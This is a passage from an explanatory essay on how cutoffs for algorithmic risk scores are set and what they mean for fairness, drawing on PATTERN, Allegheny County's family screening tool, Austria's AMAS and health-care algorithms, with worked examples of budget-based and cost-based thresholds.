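Most of these measurements rest on arrests. In the National Institute of Justice's *Stakeholder Statements Submitted in Response to the Department of Justice's Continued Review* (2022), the ACLU argued that arrests reflect police priorities more reliably than they reflect crime, and that PATTERN should predict new convictions instead. It complained that the Justice Department had refused to make this change in 2020, citing a lack of conviction data and other agencies' use of arrests. If police arrest Black people more readily than white people for the same conduct, the true overprediction on the general scale is larger than measured, and the apparent underprediction of violence may shrink or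 disappear.

The ACLU also called the setting of cutoffs "a policy choice" and said the department should analyse it as one. PATTERN's history supports that description. The consultants copied the 2021 cutoffs from shares an earlier Attorney General had approved, and the 2022 cutoffs came from a directive whose stated reasons were opportunity, disparity and safety.

Melissa Hamilton, a law professor at the University of Surrey who studies risk assessment, told NPR that PATTERN was "better than gut instinct", since the alternative was decisions by people with biases of their own (Johnson, 2022). But she said disparities were almost inevitable in a tool built on criminal history, prison discipline and education unless its makers corrected for bias in policing, prosecution, prisons and schools. The institute also defends the tool, citing its accuracy across groups and noting that no tool can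 satisfy every definition of fairness when base rates differ. It says it is still looking for ways to reduce the differences in prediction.

One way might be to make the change the ACLU wanted. In September 2023 the Bureau of Prisons announced a project with the University of California, Berkeley, to build a measure of reconviction. In 2024 the institute said it did not know when the data would be ready.

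Progress since then is hard to see. Version 1.3 was still the latest in January 2026, according to GAO. The Bureau of Prisons' *First Step Act Assessments, Programming, and Incentives* (2026), a policy issued in May, still names PATTERN as the Bureau's risk tool. *Revalidation of the first step act risk assessment* (Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn, 2025) tested the tool's accuracy and racial neutrality, but the article first appeared online in 2023. The August 2024 review therefore appears to be the newest official review, although the First Step Act calls for one every year.

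Every review so far has scored people after the fact. Those released in the 2019 fiscal year had left prison before anyone used PATTERN on them. The institute expected the next review to include the first people scored while in prison. Until such a review appears, the effect of the 2022 cutoffs on prisoners is a projection.

The value of a low-risk label also depends on whether the prison system applies the credits. BOP Reform's *Earned, Not Applied* (2026) quotes GAO's finding that, for 21,190 of 29,934 people (about 71%), the Bureau of Prisons had not applied all the credits they had earned towards a halfway house or home confinement. Changing a cutoff so that more people earn credits helps them less if they then wait in prison anyway.

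### Allegheny County's score for families

In child protection, a high-risk label can lead to an investigation of a family. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in 2016 to help staff decide which calls to its child welfare hotline to investigate. The model uses county records to estimate how likely a child is to enter foster care within two years. The result is a score from 1 to 20, and a household receives the highest score of any child in it.

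For most scores, a call worker weighs the number together with the allegation, and a higher score may influence the decision. At or above the top cutoff of 18, the county's rule is to investigate unless a supervisor takes responsibility for deciding otherwise. The rule doesn't apply when all the children are older teenagers.

In a 2023 analysis, the ACLU and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a non-profit research organisation, argued that seemingly technical choices like these were policy decisions. The choices included how to group the estimates into 20 scores, whether to give a household its highest child's score, and whether to use records from jails and public mental health services. They found that some of these choices widened the gap between the rates at which Black and other families would face a mandatory investigation. Taking the highest score, for example, makes a household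 with more children more likely to cross the cutoff, even if each child's risk is the same.

The county has defended the tool as an aid to its staff, who make the decisions. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University calculated in 2022 that following the algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the rates at which the county investigated Black and white children. Workers' decisions reduced the gap to 9 points. An economic study found that racial disparities narrowed after the county introduced the tool, though two of the study's three authors had helped to design the tool.

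The findings are compatible because the Carnegie Mellon researchers compared workers' decisions with those the algorithm would have made alone, while the economists compared workers who had the score with workers who did not. Workers may do better with the score than without it, and also better than the score alone. If so, extending the mandatory rule to lower scores could widen the racial gap, because workers would have fewer chances to correct the tool.

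## Cutoffs set by the number of places available

Allegheny County chose a score of 18 as its top cutoff, and the Attorney General chose 40 for men in federal prison. Many public programmes instead choose a number of places, because a care programme has only so many nurses and a housing department only so many inspectors. The agency ranks its cases by score and works down the list until the places run out. The cutoff is the score of the last case to get a place, so it can change with every new list.

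*Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (Kern, Bach and colleagues, 2021), a study of German job seekers, gives the rule as a formula. If there are n cases and places for a tenth of them, the cutoff is the (0.1 × n)th highest score, and the rule flags everyone at or above it. The test covered 89,710 spells of unemployment, so the cutoff was the 8,971st highest score.

A cutoff set by the number of places can fall on a score that many people share. Suppose the care programme in the running example has 600 places. After it takes all 550 people who score 0.7 or 0.9, 50 places remain for the 450 people who score 0.5. Flagging everyone at or above 0.5 would take 1,000 places, so the programme has to choose 50 of those 450 people some other way. A lottery would give about 33 of the places to group A and 17 to group B, while first come, first served might favour whichever group hears about the programme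 sooner.

When the number of places is fixed, whether a person gets one also depends on who else is on the list. If the programme has 550 places, everyone who scores 0.7 gets one. If 100 more people who score 0.9 then join group A, only 250 places remain for the 350 people at 0.7. Someone in B with that score now has a 71% chance of a place, although nothing about her has changed.

### Budgets and recall

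In the example, cutting the programme from 1,000 places to 550 raises the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.7, and recall falls from 86.8% to 58.5% in A and from 59.4% to 35.9% in B. The programme could instead equalise recall at about 48% by giving about 322 places to A and 228 to B. In A, the 150 people at 0.9 and 172 of those at 0.7 would receive places, including 255 of the 530 people who need care. In B, the 150 people at 0.7 or above and 78 of those at 0.5 would receive places, including 154 of the 320 who need care.

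The next table repeats the calculation for four budgets.

| Places | Cutoff | Recall, A | Recall, B | Recall in both groups after an equal-recall split | Places moved from A to B | True cases found, before and after the split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.9 | 25.5% | 14.1% | 20.5% | 29 | 180 and 174 |
| 550 | 0.7 | 58.5% | 35.9% | 48.2% | 78 | 425 and 409 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 86.8% | 59.4% | 73.0% | 146 | 650 and 621 |
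| 1,500 | 0.3 | 98.1% | 87.5% | 91.3% | 121 | 800 and 776 |

Equal recall means fewer people who need care get a place, because each place that moves goes from someone more likely to need care to someone less likely to. With 550 places, the split moves 78 from people in A with a 70% chance of needing care to people in B with a 50% chance. About 55 people in A who need care lose their places and about 39 in B who need it gain one, a net loss of about 16.

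A person in A who scored 0.7 and lost her place could reasonably object that it went to someone with a lower score. But under the single cutoff, a person in B who needs care has a 36% chance of getting it, compared with 58% in A. Both complaints are accurate, and with these scores and 550 places, no division of the places would resolve both.

### Equal recall in four public programmes

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, measured how much accuracy is lost with an equal-recall split in four settings, three of which came from their work with government agencies.

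| Setting | Places | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach to people at risk of returning to jail, Johnson County, Kansas | 500 people in four months | White and non-white people |
| Safety inspections of apartment buildings, San Jose, California | Too few to inspect all 4,500 properties each year | Higher- and lower-income neighbourhoods |
| Support for students at risk of dropping out, San Salvador | 10,000 students a year | Students old for their grade and others |
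| Help for teachers' requests on DonorsChoose, a crowdfunding site | 1,000 requests in two months | Schools with higher and lower poverty |

DonorsChoose was not a partner in the research. Its public data let other people reproduce the method.

To find the split, the researchers took an earlier set of cases whose outcomes they knew. They ranked each group's cases from the highest score down and noted beside each case the share of the group's true cases found by that point. They then merged the lists, sorted them from the lowest share to the highest, and took cases from the top until the places ran out. The number taken from each group became its allotment. They applied these allotments to a later set of cases, because an agency cannot know this year's outcomes when it hands out this year's places.

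Before the adjustment, every setting had a large gap in recall. In Johnson County, recall was at least 50% higher for white people than for non-white people, and the disparity among students in San Salvador reached 250%. The adjustment reduced the gaps substantially and changed precision by no more than one percentage point in any setting. In Johnson County, the ratio of white to Black people's recall had ranged from 1.4 to 2 in different periods, and the adjustment brought it close to one.

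This is good evidence that recall can be equalised with little loss of precision. The loss is larger in the running example, where the split lowers precision by about three points at 550 places. This is probably partly because the example has only five scores, so each place that moves goes from someone with a 70% chance of the outcome to someone with a 50% chance. With finer scores, people just below a cutoff are nearly as likely to have the outcome as those just above it. Rodolfa and colleagues similarly suggest that programmes with few places work near the top of the list, where true cases are common on both sides of the cutoff. They expect larger programmes to lose more. The example partly fits this, since the number of lost cases rises from 6 to 29 as places increase from 200 to 1,000, but it falls slightly at 1,500, when few true cases are left to miss.

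The trade-off could also be larger where a model predicts much less well for one group, because that group would need many more places to reach the same recall. Recall gaps are also less stable for small groups. Hispanic people made up about 11% of the Johnson County data, and the gap between their recall and white people's varied much more from one period to the next, even after the adjustment. The study measured who would have been on the list, not whether the help worked.

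The researchers compared recall instead of false negative rates because a small programme misses nearly everybody, so two groups' false negative rates look close even when one group's recall is proportionally much higher.

### When the ranking predicts the wrong thing

An equal-recall split takes the prediction target as given, but in the best-known case of bias under a capacity limit, the bias came from the target. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial tool that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. A later reanalysis, *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, describes these programmes as capacity constrained. At the hospital studied, the tool automatically identified patients scoring above the 97th percentile for the programme.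 Doctors got information about those above the 55th percentile and considered whether to enrol them. A percentile cutoff works like a number of places, since the top 3% of patients is the same number of people however sick they are.

Black patients at the 97th percentile had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, and white patients with the same score had 3.8. The tool excluded race, and its predictions of medical costs were roughly calibrated for both groups. But because of unequal access and treatment, the health system spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of conditions, so the scores were badly miscalibrated for illness.

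The researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally sick at the cutoff. The Black share of the patients automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%, with no change in the number of places. The widely quoted 46.5% is probably more than a hospital could achieve, because the simulation used conditions that patients turned out to have in the year being predicted.

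In a second experiment, which better shows what a different score could do, the researchers trained three new models on the same data that differed only in the outcome they predicted. Among patients at or above the 97th percentile, 14.1% were Black when the model predicted total costs, 21.0% when it predicted the avoidable costs of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. The patients picked by the conditions model accounted for less of the total spending than those picked by the cost model (12.1% against 16.5%) but more of the chronic conditions (14.8% against 10.5%). Which model is more accurate depends on whether the programme is meant to find expensive patients or sick ones.

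Doctors' judgment made little difference to the share of enrolled patients who were Black, which was 19.2%. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health would have given 29.2%.

The tool's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers to try predicting a combination of health and cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Obermeyer and colleagues reported a plan to build this into a future version, which is weaker evidence than a measurement of the tool in use. In 2020 Congress asked the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality to review health algorithms that use race and ethnicity, according to *Awareness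 of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*. The hospital's tool did not use race, so a review limited to algorithms that do would miss this problem.

### Austria's middle group

A programme with limited places can concentrate on people in the middle of the list instead of starting at the top, as Austria's public employment service, the AMS, planned to do in its support for job seekers. According to Bachberger-Strolz's *Profiling, Targeting, Algorithmen, künstliche Intelligenz*, the idea dates from about 2015, when unemployment was rising faster than the budget for support.

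The service's tool, AMAS, estimated each person's chances of finding work and applied two cutoffs. People with more than a 66% chance of working at least 90 days in the next seven months had high prospects, and the service assumed they would manage with little help. People with less than a 25% chance of working at least 180 days in the next two years had low prospects, and the service would refer them to outside providers. Everyone else was in the middle group, which would get most of the support. Neither cutoff depends on the number of places, so if a recession pushed more people into the middle group than it had places for, the service would need another way to choose among them.

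Two cutoffs make it hard to predict whom a biased score will hurt. The published version of the model gave women and people from outside the EU lower estimated chances of finding work soon. A lower score helps people it moves from the high group to the middle group and harms those it moves from the middle group to the low group.

Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, ran the first test of the model on real records, those of young job seekers in Vienna. They rebuilt the model from its published description and examined the 66% cutoff, which misclassified about a third of the job seekers. Half of the people whom the model gave high prospects did not find enough work to meet the definition. Despite the lower weight for women, the model was more likely to put women than men in the high group, where they would get less support. Young women in these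 data found work more often than young men, by 9 percentage points, but the difference in the model's predictions was 19 points. Among people who did not find work, the share whom the model wrongly gave high prospects was also 19 points higher for women.

A post-processing correction for equalized odds cut that last gap from 19 points to 4, while accuracy fell only from 67% to 64%. But the share of all unsuccessful job seekers whom the model wrongly gave high prospects rose from 7% to 11%, so the correction must have worked partly by denying support to more men who needed it. The study reports the correction as a success, which it was by the study's fairness measures. These results come from one age group in one city and a reconstructed model, so they may not hold for Austria as a whole.

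The plan to favour the middle group assumed that support would achieve more there. *Algorithmic Profiling*, an evaluation by the Austrian economic research institute WIFO, found no systematic evidence that programmes work less well for people with low prospects than for people with medium ones, and concluded that moving money to the middle group would not bring the expected gains. Another version of the study, *Statistical Profiling as a Targeting Tool*, found that employment programmes helped people with low prospects more. The budget was limited, but that did not justify favouring the middle group.

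AMAS never went into full use. Advisers throughout the country were to start using it in January 2021, but the data protection authority banned it in August 2020. The authority held that the law gave the service no sufficient basis for this kind of profiling, and that advisers might sometimes rely on the score alone. A court overturned the ban that December, but Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), set that judgment aside and sent the case back. On 1 September 2025 the lower court again sided with the service because advisers kept full authority to depart from the score, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025).

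Eurofound reads the decision as supporting the tool's continued use, but VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the service had deleted all the data and development work in autumn 2020 and that its head said it would not revive the project. The five years of litigation were about data protection, so they did not settle whether 66% and 25% were reasonable cutoffs.

### The same scores under three rules

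Germany's employment agency relies mainly on caseworkers' judgment, but researchers can use its records to compare possible rules. In *When Small Decisions Have Big Impact*, Kern, Bach and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict which newly unemployed people would still be out of work after a year. They then simulated offering support to the 10% at highest risk, the 25% at highest risk, or the middle 50%, as in Austria.

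Non-German job seekers were less likely than Germans to qualify under either high-risk rule but considerably more likely to qualify under the middle rule. Actual long-term unemployment was fairly similar in the two groups, so the models exaggerated a small difference. The high-risk rules also missed more of the non-Germans who stayed out of work for a year. Men and women differed little under any rule.

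Changing the budget could also reverse which group the list favoured, even if the model stayed the same. When the researchers tried the full range of cutoffs on selected models, non-Germans were more likely than Germans to qualify under cutoffs looser than the one for the top 25%, and less likely under stricter ones. In the running example, by contrast, group A has the higher selection rate at every budget.

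The 10% rule came closest to the real difference between the groups, while the 25% rule found more of the long-term unemployed but was less even in its accuracy. Under the middle rule, job seekers with similar records more often got different results. Kern and colleagues warn that some programmes can lead to insecure jobs or harm mental health, and that being forced to take part because of a wrong prediction is a burden. Non-Germans' better chances of a place under the middle rule may therefore be worth less than they seem.

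### Does scarcity leave a choice?

An agency with 550 places can argue that it did not choose the shortage, and that giving the places to the people with the highest scores helped as many people in need as possible. In the running example this is a sound defence, since no other list of 550 is expected to contain more than 425 true cases. It is sound because the scores are calibrated for the outcome the programme is meant to address. The American hospital's list was good at identifying expensive patients but much worse at identifying sick ones, and its limited capacity did not require it to rank people by cost.

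The defence is stronger against the equal-recall split, which does find fewer cases. An agency might reasonably decide that 16 cases out of 425 are too many to give up, or that closing a 23-point gap justifies the loss. Judging by the four public programmes, the loss is often smaller. The agency has to make this decision either way, and choosing a strict ranking favours the group with more high scores.

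The number of places also limits recall, however good the ranking is. El Salvador's annual dropout rate was between 15% and 29% from 2010 to 2016. If San Salvador's rate was in that range, at least 45,000 of its roughly 300,000 students left each year, and a perfect list of 10,000 would have reached at most 22% of them. In the German data, 11,508 unemployment spells in 2016 lasted more than a year, so a perfect list of 8,971 would have missed more than a fifth of them.

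Adding places can raise B's recall without lowering A's. In the example, which starts with 550 places, giving 78 more to people in B who score 0.5 would raise B's recall to 48%. If the programme instead held a lottery among everyone who scores 0.5, regardless of group, it would need about 235 more places for B to reach that figure, and A's recall would rise too.

The manager of a care programme usually cannot create those places, so it would be unfair to blame her for the resulting cutoff. The ministry or legislature that sets the budget can create them. Cutting the programme from 1,000 places to 550 removes 33% of the people in A whom the programme was correctly reaching and 39% of those in B, even though the cut looks neutral because it changes neither the model nor the rule. Anyone with the previous year's scores, outcomes and group records could estimate those losses before approving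 the cut.

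## Setting a cutoff from the costs of errors

A budget sets the cutoff only when there are fewer places than people worth flagging. A doctor can prescribe a cheap drug to nearly every patient, and no law fixes how many defendants a court detains, so both have to decide how high a risk justifies acting. Decision theory has a rule for setting this cutoff, which requires a score that estimates a probability and a judgment of how bad each kind of error is.

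### The rule

Let p be a person's estimated probability of having the outcome. Flagging her is a mistake if she does not have it, so the expected cost of a flag is (1 − p) × the cost of a false positive. Leaving her alone is a mistake if she does have it, so the expected cost of that is p × the cost of a false negative. Flagging is cheaper when

(1 − p) × cost of a false positive < p × cost of a false negative.

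Adding p × the cost of a false positive to both sides and dividing by the sum of the two costs gives

p > cost of a false positive ÷ (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative).

The right-hand side is the cutoff. Only the ratio of the costs matters, since multiplying both by ten doesn't change the cutoff. The next table applies the rule to the running example, with a cost of 1 for the less serious error and 2 for the more serious one.

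| Cutoff | False positives | False negatives | Total cost if a miss is twice as bad | Total cost if a false alarm is twice as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 700 | 50 | 800 | 1,450 |
| 0.5 | 350 | 200 | 750 | 900 |
| 0.7 | 125 | 425 | 975 | 675 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 670 | 1,360 | 710 |

If a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, the rule gives a cutoff of 1/3. That cutoff flags everyone who scores 0.5 or more, and the total cost is 750. Also flagging the people who score 0.3 would raise the total to 800, and not flagging those who score 0.5 would raise it to 975. If a false alarm is twice as bad as a miss, the cutoff is 2/3 and the lowest total cost is 675.

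The cost of a miss is easy to get wrong. Corbett-Davies and Goel use a fuller form of the rule that includes the benefits of correct decisions as well as the costs of wrong ones, and they apply it to pretrial detention. Suppose that preventing a crime is worth twice the cost of detaining someone. An official might enter 2 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm and get a cutoff of 1/3. But detention also costs 1 when the person would have committed a crime, so a miss is worse than a correct detention by only 2 − 1 = 1. That makes the two errors equally bad, and the cutoff is 1/2. The 1/3 cutoff would detain someone with a 40% risk, which would prevent an expected 0.8 units' worth of crime at a cost of 1.

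### Reading a cutoff backwards

Conversely, a deployer that uses a cutoff of t on a calibrated score is acting as if a miss were (1 − t)/t times as bad as a false alarm, whether or not anyone has said so. The cutoff of 28% that Iscoe and colleagues chose for urinary infections implies that a missed infection is 2.6 times as bad as a wrong diagnosis. The 42.3% at which half of primary care clinicians would treat implies a ratio of 1.4. When Attorney General Garland moved men with a reoffending rate of about 49% into PATTERN's low category, he in effect treated the two errors as about equally bad.

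A budget also implies a ratio between the costs of the two errors. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) prove in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* that detaining a fixed share of defendants as safely as possible is equivalent to choosing some cost of detention. In the running example, a ministry that funds 550 care places acts as if missing someone who needs care were no worse than giving a place to someone who does not. The ministry may have a good reason, such as a better use for the money, but that reason is then part of the cost of a wasted place, and others can ask the ministry to explain it.

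When a score has few values, a cutoff fits a range of cost ratios. Flagging everyone at 0.5 or above fits any ratio from 1 to 2.3, so officials who disagree about the ratio can still agree on whom to flag. If one thinks a miss is 1.2 times as bad as a false alarm and another thinks it is 2.2 times as bad, their cutoffs are 0.45 and 0.31, but they would flag the same people. For finer scores, *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* offers measures that average a model's avoidable losses over a plausible range of cost ratios, whereas many standard measures average over every possible ratio, including absurd ones.

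In either direction, the rule works only on probabilities. To use it on another kind of score, such as the similarity score in a face search, someone must first measure how often matches at each score are correct.

### Referring doubtful cases to a person

Some deployers can also pass a case to a human reviewer. Suppose a review costs r and always reaches the right answer. Reviewing someone then costs less on average than leaving her alone if her score is above r ÷ (cost of a miss), and less than flagging her if her score is below 1 − r ÷ (cost of a false alarm). The deployer reviews everyone whose score falls between these two cutoffs.

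If a miss costs 2, a false alarm 1 and a review 0.4, the cutoffs are 0.2 and 0.6, with reviewers handling the cases in between. In the running example, the system leaves alone the 500 people at 0.1, flags the 550 at 0.7 or 0.9 and sends the other 950 to reviewers. The total cost falls from 750 to 605, including 380 for reviews. These figures assume that reviewers make no mistakes. If they got one case in ten wrong, the expected cost of reviewing someone at 0.5 would rise from 0.40 to 0.55, which is more than the 0.50 it would cost to flag that person. Reviewing people at 0.3 would still cost less than flagging them or leaving them alone.

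*From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (Canetti, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) instead uses referral to equalise error measures between groups. It gives each group its own pair of cutoffs. Under mild conditions, a deployer can choose these so that, among the cases the system decides, the groups have equal precision and an equal share of unflagged people who truly lack the outcome. On COMPAS scores for 5,278 defendants, this meant referring fewer than 20% of cases, but the rule was much stricter for Black defendants than for white ones.

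Their second method refers people at random, at rates that depend on both group and score, until the remaining cases have the same distribution of scores in each group. Any common cutoff then gives the groups equal precision and equal error rates. In the running example, the system could refer 400 people from each group. From A it would refer 150 people who score 0.5, 150 who score 0.7 and 100 who score 0.9, and from B it would refer 300 who score 0.1 and 100 who score 0.3. The remaining 600 people in each group have the same distribution of scores, and a cutoff of 0.5 gives both groups a false positive rate of 32.4% and recall of 73.1%.

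The inequality now appears among the people referred to reviewers. Of the 400 referred from A, 270 have the outcome, compared with 60 of the 400 from B. Even if reviewers never made a mistake, the false positive rate for the whole process would be 23.4% in A and 16.2% in B. Canetti and colleagues acknowledge that the impossibility results still apply to the process as a whole.

On the COMPAS data, the second method referred about 25% of all defendants when it referred only white defendants (about two-thirds of them), and about 36% when it referred only Black defendants. It mostly referred people with very high or very low scores, whereas the cost rule refers people with middle scores, where a reviewer's judgment adds most. The second method therefore seems a poor use of reviewers unless equal error rates among the automated decisions are valuable in themselves.

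Referral also burdens the person referred. Canetti and colleagues mention defendants who stay in jail while a court schedules another hearing, and loan applicants whose poverty makes a delay harder to bear. A deployer that counts only its reviewers' wages in r will refer too many people.

### Net benefit in medicine

Doctors rarely state the cost of an error as a number, but they can often say how likely a disease would have to be before they would act. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, start from that probability and use it to work out how the patient weighs the errors. They then calculate a model's net benefit. With t for the cutoff and n for the number of people,

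net benefit = (true positives − false positives × t/(1 − t)) ÷ n.

At a cutoff of 1/3, two false positives cancel one true positive. The model in the running example has a net benefit of (650 − 175)/2,000, or about 0.24, which is as good as finding 24 people with the outcome in every 100 and raising no false alarms. Flagging everybody has a net benefit of 0.14, and flagging nobody has a net benefit of 0. A decision curve plots the net benefit of each option over a range of cutoffs.

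*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) uses an invented study of men who may need a prostate biopsy, 10% of whom have a high-grade cancer. A doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one such cancer has a risk cutoff of 10%, and so regards a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. At that cutoff, using the model is equivalent to avoiding about 40 unnecessary biopsies per 100 men without missing a cancer. A doctor with a cutoff below 2% or 3% would do better to biopsy everyone. The decision curve stops at 20% because, according to the guide, it would be unreasonable to demand a higher risk before a biopsy.

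The cutoff also depends on how well the treatment works. Vickers and colleagues imagine a drug that causes a serious side effect in 1% of patients and reduces the risk of a heart attack by a tenth. If the side effect is as bad as a heart attack, the drug is worth taking only for patients whose risk of a heart attack is at least 10%. If the drug reduced the risk by a fifth, the cutoff would be 5%. When a programme becomes more effective, its original cutoff can therefore become too high.

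A model can rank patients well and still have a negative net benefit, which means using it is worse than treating nobody. Net benefit equals the share of people flagged × (precision − t)/(1 − t), where t is the cutoff, so it is negative whenever precision is lower than the cutoff. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) splits this formula further to isolate a penalty for overestimating risk among the people flagged. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning for Type 2 Diabetes Risk Prediction* (2026) tested a model on a different American health survey from the one used to train it. Among people whose predicted risk was above 50%, only 40% to 45% had diabetes. The model was useful at cutoffs between 10% and about 18%, but had a negative net benefit above that.

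Moving the cutoff may be enough to correct for miscalibrated scores. If the right cutoff is a risk of 1/3, but a third of the people who score 0.45 have the outcome, the deployer should set the cutoff at 0.45. Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, compare this correction with methods that build fairness into a model's training. They used insurance records of Americans aged 40 to 75 to predict heart attacks and strokes within ten years. They evaluated the models at cutoffs of 7.5% and 20%, the risks at which treatment guidelines for statins start the intermediate and high-risk groups. They trained some models with a penalty for differences in accuracy between groups, some with a penalty for unequal error rates, and some to perform better on the group with the worst results.

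After the researchers corrected the cutoffs for miscalibration, none of these methods gave any racial, ethnic or sex group, or patients with conditions such as diabetes, more net benefit than an ordinary model trained on everybody. Strong penalties for unequal error rates made the rates more equal but reduced net benefit in every racial and ethnic group, mostly by distorting the scores. Correcting the cutoffs recovered most of the lost benefit but made the error rates unequal again.

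This is good evidence that unequal error rates need not mean that a model serves one group badly, at least for statins. Pfohl and colleagues explicitly assume that the records measure heart disease equally well in every group, that no shortage limits treatment, and that a given risk justifies treatment equally in every group. They also assume that statins reduce everyone's risk by the same proportion, 27.5%.

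*Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) proposes comparing each group's net benefit before and after a model is introduced, and improving the result for the group with the least. In the running example, with a cutoff of 1/3, the model adds 0.045 in A and 0.135 in B, even though net benefit with the model is higher in A (0.34) than in B (0.135). This is because the best policy without the model would be to flag everyone in A, for a net benefit of 0.295, and nobody in B, for a net benefit of 0. When places are short, the paper suggests letting the worst-served groups keep cutoffs closer to the clinical ideal, which lowers the total net benefit somewhat.

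Researchers have also begun to build the cutoff into training. Gorgels, Barreñada and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing for the decision not the prediction*, train models on a smoothed version of net benefit at a chosen cutoff. Each model is therefore trained for a particular cost ratio, and a deployer that weighs the errors differently may need another one.

### Can the weighing be left out of the science?

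Long before machine learning, philosophers debated whether experts can avoid weighing the consequences of errors. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists cannot. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, a scientist should demand a great deal of evidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, because people could die if she is wrong.

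A well-known reply is that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let whoever has to act weigh the consequences. A system that keeps the score separate from the cutoff works the same way. A developer who supplies a calibrated probability leaves the weighing to the deployer, unless the developer also sets a default cutoff.

A developer can leave the choice of cutoff to others, but producing the score already requires value judgments. Biddle (2020), in *On Predicting Recidivism*, argues that designing machine learning systems, including tools for predicting reoffending, involves trade-offs that reflect values. Someone had to decide that PATTERN would predict arrests instead of convictions, and that a hospital's tool would predict spending instead of illness. Someone also has to decide when a probability is accurate enough to publish,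 which depends on how people will use it.

### The case for one common cutoff

The cost rule depends only on a person's probability and two costs, so if the costs are the same for everyone, the cutoff should be too. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove this for pretrial detention. They measure the cost of detaining one person, c, in violent crimes prevented. Detaining someone whose probability of committing a violent crime is p then has an expected value of p − c, so the best rule is to detain everyone whose p is at least c. A court that used a higher cutoff for one group would release some people who were more likely to commit a violent crime than others it detained.

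Another argument for a common cutoff is equal treatment, since nobody is jailed at a risk level at which a member of another group would be released. Economists call it taste-based discrimination when a decision-maker accepts a worse result to treat a group differently, and a common cutoff on accurate scores rules that out.

Another argument for a single cutoff is that it can be best for each group separately. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that victims usually know the people who commit violent crimes against them, so detention mostly protects the same community that loses a member to jail. In the running example, if a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, a cutoff of 1/3 gives a total cost of 380 in A and 370 in B, and no other cutoff gives either group a lower total. If each group bears the costs of both kinds of error, neither has a reason to want a different cutoff.

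Applying the same cutoff to everyone can still produce large disparities. Corbett-Davies and colleagues studied 3,377 defendants in Broward County and calculated what would happen if a court detained the riskiest 30%. It would detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it would detain 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants. This is another example of infra-marginality, and the researchers argue that closing the gap would reduce public safety.

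*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) proves that calibrated scores can sometimes be constructed to give equal error rates across groups at a common cutoff, and identifies exactly when this is possible. Such scores can be no more accurate than the best available score, and may be less accurate.

Treating equal risks equally may also require a model to use race or sex. *Designing equitable algorithms* gives the example of diabetes screening. If the model ignores race and ethnicity, nearly 14% of Asian patients miss a screening expected to benefit them, and about 9% of white patients get one whose expected costs outweigh its benefits. The cutoff is the same for everyone, but the scores understate the risk for Asian patients and overstate it for white patients.

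### Objections that move the cutoff

Errors may not cost everyone the same. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that different cutoffs might be justified if detaining Black defendants did more social harm than detaining white defendants. In the running example, suppose that a miss costs 2 in both groups, and a false alarm costs 1 in B but 3 in A. The cutoff stays at 1/3 in B and rises to 0.6 in A, so the court stops detaining the 300 people in A who score 0.5. The total cost in A falls from 860 to 710. This objection to a single cutoff uses the same cost rule and the same scores. Its weakness is that costs often vary more within groups than between them. For example, a parent of small children loses more from a month in jail than most people do, whatever her group.

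The deployer's costs may also differ from those of the people it scores. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, give each side its own table of costs. A lender that loses 9 on a default and earns 1 on a repaid loan breaks even when the probability of repayment is 90%. That calculation leaves out the applicant's loss from a wrong refusal. If refusing an applicant who would have repaid costs her 3, and the lender has to count this, a wrong refusal costs 4 instead of 1 and the cutoff falls to 9/13, or 69%. Corbett-Davies and Goel agree that a bank's best cutoff may not be society's. They add that a single cutoff is still best once someone has decided how to weigh the two. On that view, counting applicants' losses moves the cutoff but does not require a separate one for each group.

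Decisions also have later effects that the rule leaves out. A loan can pay for training that raises the borrower's income, or become a debt that ruins her credit. Valdrighi and colleagues model lenders whose decisions change applicants' scores before they apply again. They show that a fairer policy can also end up better for the lender if disadvantaged applicants at the break-even point become less costly to the lender after getting a loan than after being refused. In their tests on American credit score data, some policies that gave fairness little weight turned out worse than fairer ones once scores had changed. But when they measured the lender's success by its error rate, that rate sometimes fell because applicants had become less creditworthy, so a lender's success is a poor sign that borrowers are doing well.

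### Objections to the score

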